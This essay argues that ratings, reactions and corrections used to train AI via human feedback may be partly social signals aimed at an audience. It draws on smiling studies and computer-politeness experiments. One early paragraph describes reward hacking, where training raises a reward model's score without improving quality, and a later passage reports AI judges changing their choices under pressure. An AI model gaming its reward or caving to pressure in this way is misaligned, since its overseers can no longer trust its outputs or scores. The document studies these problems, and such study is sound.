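# Human feedback to AI as social signaling

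## How AI systems learn from human feedback

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold on a reply to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as training data, treating each one as evidence that the reply was good. They labeled replies 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they didn't. They trained a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how likely a given reply was to receive a heart, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that this model rated as likely to get one.

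Developers use human feedback because they cannot write down exactly what they want. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, but that skill alone does not make it helpful or safe. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief, but people can often recognize a good answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the whole approach to that observation. Developers collect people's judgments and train the model on them. The standard version of this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

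The method assumes that a heart or a high score reflects what the rater, whether an ordinary user or a paid annotator, thinks of the output. But human expressions do not always directly reflect what people think or feel. People smile far more when someone can see them, which suggests that a smile is partly a message to an audience. If ratings, reactions and corrections are also partly messages, a system that takes them at face value will learn something other than what its raters think.

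### From a judgment to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a pipeline with three stages. In the first, people write examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. This produces a system that follows instructions, but good examples are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy. People usually find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one.

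In the second stage, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts the model until the responses that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score text that no human has seen, so a limited number of human choices can guide a much larger amount of training.

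In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how heavily the movement counts against it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people value. Without it, training can push the language model toward odd responses that happen to score well.

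Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward goes up but the quality it was meant to represent does not. It can happen even when the reward model's average error is low, because training searches for high scores and so tends to find the outputs that the model overrates, including kinds of output that were rare or absent when the raters made their choices. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can predict human choices it wasn't trained on and still be a bad thing to optimize. Training may therefore amplify a small bias in the feedback, whatever its cause.

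Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on raters' comparisons. It still assumes the same mathematical link between a rater's choice and the value of the response, so any error in that assumption affects it too.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The link in question is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

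P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two responses' values, which nobody observes directly. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's value rises further above B's.

β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the underlying values. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. The rater picks A about 73% of the time if β = 1, 95% if β = 3, and 55% if β = 0.2. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of the annotator's reliability or expertise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call it a coefficient for how rational the human is. The basic version of the formula leaves β out, which is the same as setting it to 1 for every rater. Richer versions give each rater a separate β, but even these often hold it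 fixed across topics, though a rater may be reliable on recipes and unreliable on tax law.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, estimating the gap in value between two responses from raters' choices. If raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate with β = 1 is a gap of about 1. A gap of 2 with β = 0.5 fits the same data equally well. By themselves, these choices determine only β multiplied by the gap, and they give no information about the absolute value of either response.

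Meta's model of hearts was a yes-or-no classifier that estimated the chance of a heart for one reply at a time, since a heart doesn't compare two replies. Han and colleagues used Bradley–Terry for a separate reward model, which they fitted to paid annotators' comparisons of helpfulness.

### Ratings, reactions and corrections

Ratings are judgments that someone has asked for. Most of those used in training come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and some come from ordinary users when an app shows them two answers side by side or a pair of thumb buttons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual form as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but reduced each answer to A or B before training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. Lambert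 also asks how annotators' workplace context affects the ratings they record, a question few developers have discussed in public. Whoever checks a paid annotator's work is an obvious potential audience for the ratings.

Reactions are expressive responses that people give without being asked, mostly during ordinary use. Examples include a heart or another emoji, or a facial expression in front of a camera. Reactions are free to collect but sparse. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart.

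A rater gives a correction by changing the output or saying what should change. Users do this when they rewrite a chatbot's paragraph or tell it that a date is wrong, and people working beside a robot do it when they push its arm onto a better path. Experts also give corrections for training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert provides long written comments as well as scores, and the comments are used to update a reward model on tasks that no program can check. Reward models trained on the scores alone were much less robust, so the comments evidently contained useful information that was missing from the scores.

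Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover these seemingly very different kinds of data. They treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, some of which the person never sees listed. Pushing a robot's arm counts as choosing the resulting path over the paths that a different push, or no push, would have produced. Praise counts as choosing what the robot did over what the person had expected it to do. In every case, the chance of a choice rises with β times the value of the robot behavior that the choice stands for. The formula does not represent how the choice will look to anyone else.

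### Report, error, signal and teaching

Suppose a user taps the heart under a chatbot's draft of a condolence letter. The tap enters the training data as a 1, whatever her reason for it. If she thinks the draft is good and taps to say so, the tap is a report. If her thumb slipped or she misread the draft, it is a random error. If she taps because her sister is reading over her shoulder and ignoring a kind letter would seem cold, it is a social signal, meaning feedback shaped by its expected effect on an audience. If she finds the letter mediocre but shorter than the last three, and taps in the hope of getting more short ones, it is teaching.

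Raters may have weaker preferences than learning from human feedback assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and many justified a choice they had not made. This suggests that many comparisons rest on no firm preference, but it does not show that the first choice was dishonest or arbitrary, since people may simply forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. When preferences are weak, the setting may have more influence on which response people choose, though this is an inference because Wu did not vary who was watching.

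Random error is the problem the standard method handles best. In the earlier pair, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and β = 1. If half the raters stop reading and choose by coin toss, A's share falls from 73% to about 62%. The estimated gap shrinks to roughly 0.5, but A still comes out ahead, and more data will make the ordering more certain. If that half instead always chooses B because it is the gentler reply and they do not want to seem harsh, A's share drops to 37%. The fitted reward model then scores B higher, and collecting more data from the same people only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. These figures are invented, but the difference is general, because a low β can account for careless choices but not for a consistent bias toward one kind of reply.

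The effect of wrong labels also depends on which comparisons are mislabeled. When Wu flipped labels at random, the average margin between chosen and rejected responses halved after one-sixth of the labels were flipped in the smaller of two reward models, and after about one-third in the larger. Flipping the 30% of labels on which the responses were closest nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. A rater's wish to look kind or clever would presumably affect close comparisons first, since choosing the slightly worse response loses little. If so, social motives would change the labels whose errors damage reward models most, though Wu's flips were made by a program, not by raters with such motives.

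A social signal can also be honest. If the user taps the heart because her sister is there, but does admire the condolence letter, her feedback is a social signal that matches her opinion. The test for a social signal is whether she would still have tapped the heart if she thought nobody would see it. The audience can also be the company that runs the chatbot, or the chatbot itself if she half-consciously treats it as someone with feelings. People also act as their own audience, giving feedback that lets them see themselves as generous or fair.

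Even sincere feedback can mislead a system that learns from it, because of the feedback people do not give. Meta recorded every reply without a heart as a 0. Some of those zeros came from users who disliked the reply, but others must have come from users who liked it and saw no reason to show it, or who did not know the button existed. A model trained on this data learns when people show approval, which depends only partly on how good the reply was.

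Teaching is easy to confuse with signaling because both aim at an effect, but a teacher wants the system to do something different next time, and may want that just as much when nobody will ever know. Jeon and colleagues draw a related distinction between information that people purposefully communicate to a robot and information they leak, as when someone switches the robot off in a panic. Teaching is purposeful, but so is simply reporting how good an answer was, and the two need to be interpreted differently. Praise for a half-right answer may mean "keep going this way", but a system that treats it as a report on the answer's quality will learn that half-right is good enough. A user can also have more than one of these motives for a single rating, particularly if they treat the chatbot as both pupil and audience.

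Developers could look for some signs of social signaling in their own data, but few seem to publish even the simplest check, which is how often raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most did not report this figure. High agreement would not rule out social signaling, because raters who share a politeness norm will agree with each other.

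### How much training still depends on human feedback

Human judgments are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether an answer matches a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they also use other AI models as judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI judge assesses each item in a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a single score.

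Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt and an AI preference less than a cent, and says AI feedback has become the default. Yet leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that paid crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

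Liu and colleagues argue that checkable rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it, because a program can verify a proof or a test result but cannot check helpfulness, tone or style. Raters also have the most reason to care how their judgments look when they are judging these qualities. AI judges do not clearly solve this problem, since human labels are still needed to show whether their scores can be trusted. AI judges can also yield to social pressure. When Wu explicitly pressured them to change a choice they had just made, the median model did so in 91% of trials. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are less noisy but more biased. The claim about human data holds only if raters' errors are mostly random.

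## What studies of smiling found about audiences

Researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether raters' errors are random, because they have no separate record of what the raters thought. Psychologists who study smiling can watch people's faces during events that would please almost anyone, compare moments when there is someone to smile at with moments when there isn't, and ask people how they felt. Their research did not involve AI, but it offers some of the clearest evidence that an audience can bias an expression in one direction.

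### Bowlers, hockey fans and pedestrians

Bowling separates seeing the result from facing other people, two moments that usually coincide. When the ball hits the pins, the bowler is still looking down the lane, away from everyone else, and turns to face friends a few seconds later. If a smile simply expressed pleasure, it should appear when the pins fall.

Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, reported four field studies of when people smile. In the first, they observed 1,793 balls at a bowling alley. Bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not reliably after a strike or a spare (knocking down all the pins with one ball or two). For another 166 balls, they compared bowlers' expressions when facing the pins and when facing their friends. At a hockey game, they coded 3,726 faces to see whether fans smiled when they were socially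 involved and when events had just gone their team's way. Finally, they observed 663 pedestrians, some talking and some not, in pleasant and unpleasant weather.

Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, restate the main smiling rates:

| People observed | Interacting with others | Not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers | 42% | 4% |
| Hockey fans | 27% | 12% |
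| Pedestrians | 62% | 12% |

The bowlers are the most informative case because both of their figures measure smiling after a good throw. They also show the largest gap, about tenfold. Hockey fans smiled only about twice as often when they were interacting, and they also smiled after events that favored their team, so the game itself mattered too. Pedestrians were only slightly more likely to smile in nice weather than in unpleasant weather.

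Kraut and Johnston concluded from their 1979 studies that smiling was strongly associated with social motivation and erratically associated with emotional experience. But they had to guess at people's emotions from events. A sunny day is a weak reason to be happy, and people who are talking may smile because the conversation is funny. *Why Bowlers Smile*, a later account by Kraut, compares the human smile to the bared-teeth display that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation.

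### Smiling among people who say they are happy

Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995), whose results Crivelli and colleagues summarize, later observed Olympic gold medalists at their award ceremonies and asked some of them how they had felt. The medalists smiled up to 76% of the time while they received their medals or greeted the crowd, 10% of the time while they waited behind the podium, and 3% of the time during the national anthem. Those who described their feelings reported similar happiness throughout.

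Ruiz-Belda and colleagues (2003) returned to studying bowlers and added soccer fans, again asking people about their emotions. Happy bowlers who had just made a strike smiled with probability .78 when interacting with someone and .09 when not. For happy fans whose team had just scored, the probabilities were .70 and .07.

Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) argued that flawed methods had produced all of these results. They objected, for example, that a bowler may face the pins for only a moment, while a smile can take up to about four seconds to form. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the medal ceremonies, because the two quiet periods lasted about 18 and 23 seconds on average.

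Contrary evidence also came from the Athens Olympics, where Matsumoto and Willingham found that 29 of 40 judo fighters gave a Duchenne smile on winning a medal match. A Duchenne smile contracts the muscles around the eyes as well as those that pull up the corners of the mouth. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers came to regard it as a better sign of enjoyment than other smiles, partly because depressed patients showed more Duchenne smiles when they left treatment than when they entered it. Matsumoto and Willingham thought a fighter's first expression came too early for the crowd to have shaped it.

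Crivelli and colleagues pointed out that the Athens evidence came from 190 of the 2,735 still photographs a sports photographer had taken. A photographer may well favor expressive moments. The researchers instead filmed judo matches at a Spanish under-23 championship and coded every facial movement of 55 winners for seven seconds after victory. Only 13 smiled. Eight of those smiles were Duchenne smiles, all made while the fighter was facing the audience and gesturing to it. In a second study, 21% of fighters who had won instantly at major international competitions gave Duchenne smiles.

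This is better evidence than the photographs, but it does not establish causation. Fighters were not randomly assigned to face the crowd, and the happiest may have been the most likely to turn and wave. The size of the win also seems to have mattered, since 7 of the 26 medalists gave a Duchenne smile, compared with only 1 of the 29 winners of preliminary matches.

In these studies, people smiled more when they had someone to address. Being visible to others doesn't seem to be enough, since the medalists and fighters were in full view the whole time, and the medalists barely smiled during the anthem while a stadium watched. An anthem may call for a solemn face, though, which would itself be a social signal.

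### Audiences in the imagination

People smile even when they are alone, which is puzzling if smiles are messages. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, Fridlund (1991) proposed that people who are alone often interact with imagined others or with themselves, as when they rehearse conversations, remember friends or scold themselves. An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) asked people to imagine enjoying themselves, and recorded more smiling when the imagined scene was more sociable.

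For the 1991 experiment, Fridlund recruited 64 undergraduates, half men and half women, and showed each one a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen came and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend and were split into three groups. One group thought the friend was taking psychological tests down the hall, a second thought the friend was watching the same tape in another room, and the third watched with the friend in the next seat. The friends who left the room did not actually take tests or watch the tape.

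Fridlund measured smiling with electrodes over the cheek muscles that pull up the corners of the mouth. He told the students that the electrodes picked up brain waves, and added dummy ones on the head and hand to make this believable. None of the students guessed that the study was about company. Afterward they rated how happy they had felt during the tape. The table gives the muscle readings in microvolts, converted back from the logarithmic scale on which Fridlund averaged them.

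| Where the student believed the friend was | Left cheek | Right cheek | Happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 14.8 | 20.2 | 58.1 |
| Taking tests nearby | 18.2 | 19.7 | 60.8 |
| Watching the same tape elsewhere | 26.6 | 26.1 | 53.6 |
| In the next seat | 27.4 | 26.8 | 65.4 |

Students who only believed that a friend was watching the same tape smiled about as much as those who had the friend beside them, and clearly more than those who came alone. They also reported the lowest average happiness of the four groups, though the differences in happiness could have been due to chance. Having a friend who was supposedly busy with tests made little difference, but Fridlund was cautious about that comparison.

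Across all 64 students, the viewing condition predicted smiling, but rated happiness did not. With only 16 students in each group and one happiness rating for 13 minutes of tape, though, the study could easily have missed a modest link between feeling and smiling. Fridlund acknowledged that the results did not rule out a role for emotion. He also could not say how imagining a friend affected smiling. Students might have pictured the friend's face, or smiled from habit in a situation that usually calls for it.

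Even the students who came alone smiled more during the tape than before it. Fridlund suggested that they too might have had an audience in mind, such as an absent friend or the experimenter, since few people sitting alone in a psychology laboratory feel sure that nobody is observing them. This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because an imagined audience can explain almost any solitary smile, and Fridlund conceded that nobody could ever rule one out completely. However, an experimenter can make an audience more or less salient and see whether smiling changes.

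Fridlund later developed a broader account, the behavioral ecology view, in which facial expressions are tools for influencing other people. On this view a smile has no fixed emotional meaning, and may greet, reassure, show solidarity or cover embarrassment, depending on the situation. None of this requires calculation or insincerity. *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants* reports that an audience affects babies' smiling, apparently without any change in emotion, at an age when they are very unlikely to be managing their reputations.

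### How closely expressions follow feelings

The main rival is Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions, which holds that happiness, anger, fear and a few other emotions each produce a characteristic expression. Audiences matter in Ekman's account too, because people learn display rules, which are social conventions for exaggerating, muting or masking the expressions their faces would otherwise show. Since both theories accept that public smiles can mislead, they disagree mainly about private ones. If Ekman is right, smiles should track happiness best when people are alone.

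Fridlund's students did not fit that prediction. The link between smiling and rated happiness was close to zero among those who came alone and strongest among those who sat with a friend, though even then it was not statistically significant. Fridlund also pointed to an older experiment by Ancoli (1979), in which people who were alone rated themselves equally happy watching clips of a monkey, a dog and an ocean scene, but smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. The published version of the study, which Ekman co-wrote, left out the ocean data.

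Other experiments suggest that both feelings and social motives contribute to smiling. Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer measured both in a pair of studies. In *Social motives and emotional feelings as determinants of facial displays* (1999), friends did the same task or different ones, in the same room or in separate rooms, while a control group took part alone. Everyone watched two film clips that differed in how much positive feeling they aroused. Both feelings and social motives affected people's facial expressions.

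In the other study, *Social motives, emotional feelings, and smiling* (Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer, 1999), a friend or a stranger told people stories by tape recorder, by telephone or face to face. The social setting changed how much listeners smiled, apparently by affecting their social motives. Listeners also smiled more at funnier stories, but differences in the emotion they reported did not explain this.

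Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of six emotions, including happiness. The average effect size for emotions occurring with their full predicted expressions was .13, or .23 if partial expressions counted. The intensity of emotion and expression had an average correlation of .30, so differences in reported emotion accounted for about 9% of the variation in expression. They concluded that the classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

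Witkower and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures in their reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They noted that the association was larger than 76% of the pooled effects that earlier reviews had reported in social and personality psychology. They also objected that the main analyses left out studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over time. Much of this dispute is about what counts as a strong relationship. A correlation of .30 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but anyone who inferred a person's feelings from their face on a single occasion would often be wrong.

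The omission of studies that follow the same person probably matters. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* tracked tennis players through competitive matches and found a within-player correlation of .58 between the intensity of positive feelings and of positive expressions after points they had won. Comparing each player only with himself or herself removes much of the effect of differences in how expressive people are and how they use rating scales. Tennis players compete in front of other people, so expressions in company can follow feelings fairly closely.

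Recent reviews take a middle position. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) report general agreement that people are more likely to smile when they are happy, but call the relationship weak and variable. Nikolic et al. (2026), introducing a set of papers on how people produce expressions, write that bodily signals, emotion circuits and people's appraisals of a situation interact, and that social learning shapes the outcome as a child develops.

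### How much a smile reveals

The field studies measured how often happy people smile. Anyone who sees a smile and wants to know whether the person is happy needs a second number, which is how often unhappy people smile in the same setting. The two combine by Bayes' rule:

odds of happiness after a smile = odds before × P(smile if happy) / P(smile if unhappy)

Ruiz-Belda and colleagues found that happy bowlers smiled at a rate of .78 in company and .09 alone, where "alone" means only that they were not interacting with anyone. If, hypothetically, unhappy people smiled with probability .60 in company, out of politeness, and .01 alone, a smile in company would multiply the odds of happiness by .78/.60, or 1.3, and a smile alone would multiply them by .09/.01, or 9. For someone equally likely to be happy or unhappy beforehand, the smile in company would raise the chance of happiness from 50%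 to about 57%, and the smile alone would raise it to 90%.

The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers. If unhappy people smiled in company with probability .10 instead of .60, a smile in company would multiply the odds that the person is happy by 7.8 and be almost as informative as a smile given alone. The field studies of happy people do not measure how often unhappy people smile in company. They show that equally happy people smile much more in company, but not that those smiles are uninformative.

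The absence of a smile is also evidence. With the original hypothetical rates, a straight face in company lowers the chance that someone is happy from 50% to about 35%. A straight face in private lowers it only to 48%, because hardly anyone smiles when alone. In this example, a private smile is stronger evidence of happiness than a smile in company, but private smiles are so rare that an observer learns almost the same amount on average in both settings. That amount is about 0.028 bits per person, while a full bit would settle whether the person is happy. Developers could face a similar trade-off if they made reactions private and users then gave fewer of them.

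### From smiles to ratings

People often smile involuntarily. Dawel and colleagues describe two systems of nerves that control the face, one that responds involuntarily to emotion and one under voluntary control. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but do not smile spontaneously at something pleasant, and others have the reverse problem. Giving a rating, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, is a voluntary act, so the smiling studies bear most directly on systems that learn from people's facial expressions, and only by analogy on systems that learn from ratings.

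It is not clear whether this difference weakens or strengthens an audience's influence. A paid annotator has a specific question to answer, written guidelines and time to think, all of which could weaken it. But the annotator could also use that time to consider how a harsh score will look to whoever checks the work. The tenfold gap among bowlers can't be used to estimate the size of any such effect.

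Friends affect whether a bowler shows pleasure, and an audience may likewise affect whether users who like a reply give it a heart. Meta, which counted missing hearts as zeros, would then have made the same mistake as someone who concluded that bowlers dislike strikes because they rarely smile while facing the pins.

Fridlund listed talking to pets, houseplants and errant golf balls among the ways people are social while alone. A chatbot seems more likely to serve as an audience than any of these because it answers in full sentences, though his experiment did not test anything like a chatbot. If raters do imagine it as an audience, removing their names would not make the ratings feel private.

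Intuition is a poor guide to the size of these effects. Fridlund described his experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who specialized in emotion and the face, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups expected smiling to rise and fall with happiness across the four conditions, and both underestimated the effect of a friend who was not in the room. The graduate students also expected an almost perfect correlation between smiling and happiness among people who watched alone. A developer who feels sure that raters are candid when nobody is watching relies on much the same intuition. Testing it would take an experiment like Fridlund's, in which raters judge the same output and only the apparent audience changes.

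## Whether people soften their ratings for the machine or its makers

Fridlund's experiment varied where students thought a friend was. A similar experiment on ratings would first have to choose an audience to replace the friend. That audience could be the chatbot, the developers who will read the rating, the manager who checks a paid annotator's work, the researcher running a study, a bystander, or the rater, who may have a self-image to maintain.

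These audiences would bias ratings in different ways. Someone who wants to spare the chatbot's feelings should give kinder scores in the chat window than on a separate form. Someone who wants to please the developers should be just as kind on the form, since the developers read it too. A paid annotator who wants to pass a quality check has no particular reason to be kind, and should drift toward the answer they think the checker expects. The effect of self-image is the hardest to test, because raters are their own audience in every setting.

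### Politeness to a computer

Diners usually give kinder answers about a meal when the chef asks than when a stranger does. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that others would approve of "social desirability bias." In the 1990s, Nass, Moon and Carney asked whether people would be polite to a computer in the same way, and they published the full account in 1999.

A computer showed Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. It marked the same eight questions correct for every student, whatever they answered, and praised its own teaching after each question. The praise was meant to make the polite answer obvious when the students later rated the session. They rated it on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". One group entered its ratings on the same computer,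 another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper.

In the 1994 report of this research, students who answered on the computer they were judging gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered on the other computer. Their answers were also more alike, which might be expected if people were using a polite formula. Across the two experiments in the 1999 account, ratings given on the original computer were 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations higher, a very large difference for social psychology. The students used computers every day, and people in these studies denied that they had been polite to a machine. The researchers concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that a computer has feelings. Their theory became known as "computers are social actors", and much of the later research on chatbots and robots built on it.

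But each group had only 10 people. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations, which is very large, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So if the true effect is modest, any significant result will exaggerate it.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper version. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or a different one, and answers varied about as much in both groups. By a rough calculation, these data are consistent with a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, which allows for a little politeness but not for an effect of the original size.

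Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. Students in the early 1990s mostly used computers to write documents and email, and few had seen a computer comment on their performance. Heyselaar also points out a weakness in the replication. People now tend to assume that all their devices are connected, so participants might have thought the first computer would receive whatever they typed into the second, and been polite on both.

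An experiment at the Bundeswehr University Munich found no evidence that people soften their ratings of a robot when the robot itself asks for them, though a humanoid robot seems more likely than a desktop computer to elicit politeness. In the experiment, 107 students each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and then rated it aloud to Pepper itself, to a smaller humanoid robot, or to a tablet computer. Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked the questions, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was statistically significant. If people were being polite, they should have been frankest with the tablet and given it the lowest ratings, but likability was highest there, as were ratings of the conversation.

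The Munich experiment had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The researchers had planned for a medium to large effect, and calculated afterward that they would have needed 222 people to detect a typical one. The conversation was also short and pleasant, so participants may have had little criticism to hold back.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried the same design with a life-sized virtual character called MAX, and Carolus and colleagues tried it with smartphones. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when people gave them on, or to, the machine they were judging.

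| What people judged | Participants | Difference in ratings, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1990s | 10 per group | +1.07 to +2.06 |
| Virtual character | 63 | +0.66 for competence against a questionnaire in the same room; no clear difference on three other scales |
| Smartphone | 108 | +0.02 against another phone; +0.57 against the participant's own phone |
| Humanoid robot (likability) | 107 | +0.41 against another robot; −0.06 against a tablet |
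| Desktop computer, 2022 | 132 | −0.03 |

Carolus and colleagues expected people to be franker on their own phones because people feel closer to those phones. But a participant's own phone may also feel more private than a laboratory's. If so, participants softened their ratings mainly for the researchers rather than for the phone they were rating.

Later tests have not reproduced the large effect, but a small one could still exist. None of these experiments used a chatbot built on a large language model, so it is debatable how far they apply to today's systems. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the idea that the effect fades with familiarity, but predicts that people will treat chatbots as social actors for now, because the technology is still emerging and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer. By contrast, *One size fits all?* reports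 that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. It also cites research in which people cooperated more with other people than with robots.

If novelty explains why people soften their ratings, the softening should be strongest in a user's first weeks with a chatbot and fade after that. Developers could check this by comparing early and later ratings, but they would need to account for the fact that the chatbot may change in the meantime and that the people who keep using it are probably the ones who like it. If the pattern held, a company that had trained mostly on feedback from new users would have relied on its most lenient and least informative ratings.

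Developers usually put the heart or thumbs-up button directly under the chatbot's reply, which corresponds to rating a computer on that same computer. If people are polite to chatbots at all, their politeness is most likely to affect ratings given there.

### Scores, words and tone in chatbot use

Some evidence comes from people using chatbots, though none of it varies the audience. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six chatbots. An automated interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then asked about the experience and requested a score from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 1,206 sessions after removing incomplete and careless ones.

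The workers' average score was 4.58, but they sounded less impressed in interviews. A language model marked each of their answers about their general impression as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good), and these marks averaged 1.97. On a scale from 0 to 100, the explicit score would be about 90 and the interview score about 49.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the second score was made rather than from politeness. The interviewer had asked for suggested improvements, and a worker who said the chatbot was helpful but talked too much could easily end up with a 2. The gap was also much smaller for more specific questions. On the same 0-to-100 scale, answers about whether the chatbot had understood the request came to 80, and those about whether it was credible came to 68.

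The same automated interviewer collected both the ratings and the interview answers, so the audience did not change between the two measures. Liu, Wang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people differ in how leniently they use rating scales and may not think much about the number they give. They regard the interview answers as closer to what users really thought.

The explicit scores ranked the chatbots differently from the interview scores for general impression. Llama 3.3 had the highest explicit score, 4.71, but the second-lowest interview score, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest explicit score, 4.38, and the second-highest interview score. This counts against the idea that everyone simply added a few points out of kindness, which would have raised all the scores without changing their order. Across users, explicit scores were only weakly related to the opinions people expressed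 in words, perhaps partly because so many people gave a 5 that the scores had little room to vary. A developer who trained on the explicit scores would have learned very little about which chatbot people preferred, whatever the workers' motives.

If courtesy toward chatbots were habitual, it ought to show in the way people talk to them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. A language model sorted the conversations by the user's tone:

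| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Blunt | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

"Blunt" means terse commands, with no softening and no acknowledgment of what the chatbot has done. "Polite" conversations include a "please" or "thank you", hedged requests or some appreciation. Blunt and neutral conversations are hard to tell apart, and the researchers could check the sorting only on a small set of public conversations from another source, because privacy rules kept them from reading the Claude conversations. But "please" and "thank you" are easy to spot, so the main finding, that about 94% of conversations contain no particular courtesy, is probably sound.

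Users were also willing to point out problems. About half of the conversations ran into difficulty, and in about half of those the user tried to fix it directly, for example by correcting the output or supplying missing information. People who worried about hurting a chatbot's feelings would presumably do this less.

This evidence counts against routine courtesy, but it concerns tone rather than ratings. The 1990s experiments were about what people say when asked for their opinion, and someone can be curt with a machine and still rate it generously. The people who press rating buttons may also be unusual, since so few replies get any reaction. If the 6% of users who are polite or deferential were ten times as likely as everyone else to give a thumbs-up, they would supply about 39% of all thumbs-ups. The tenfold difference is invented, but a small courteous minority could have a large influence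 on training data even though the typical user is curt.

### Pleasing the people behind the machine

The Munich researchers asked participants whom they had been thinking of while rating the robot. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 2.54 for thinking of a programmer who might see their ratings and 3.30 for thinking about the human behind the machine. Answers varied widely, so some participants thought about these people a good deal and others hardly at all.

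People also seem to adjust their behavior more for a human audience than for a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. As in the smiling research, some of which was Fridlund's own, people's behavior changed with what they believed about their audience. The study was about interviews, though, and did not ask anyone to rate an AI system.

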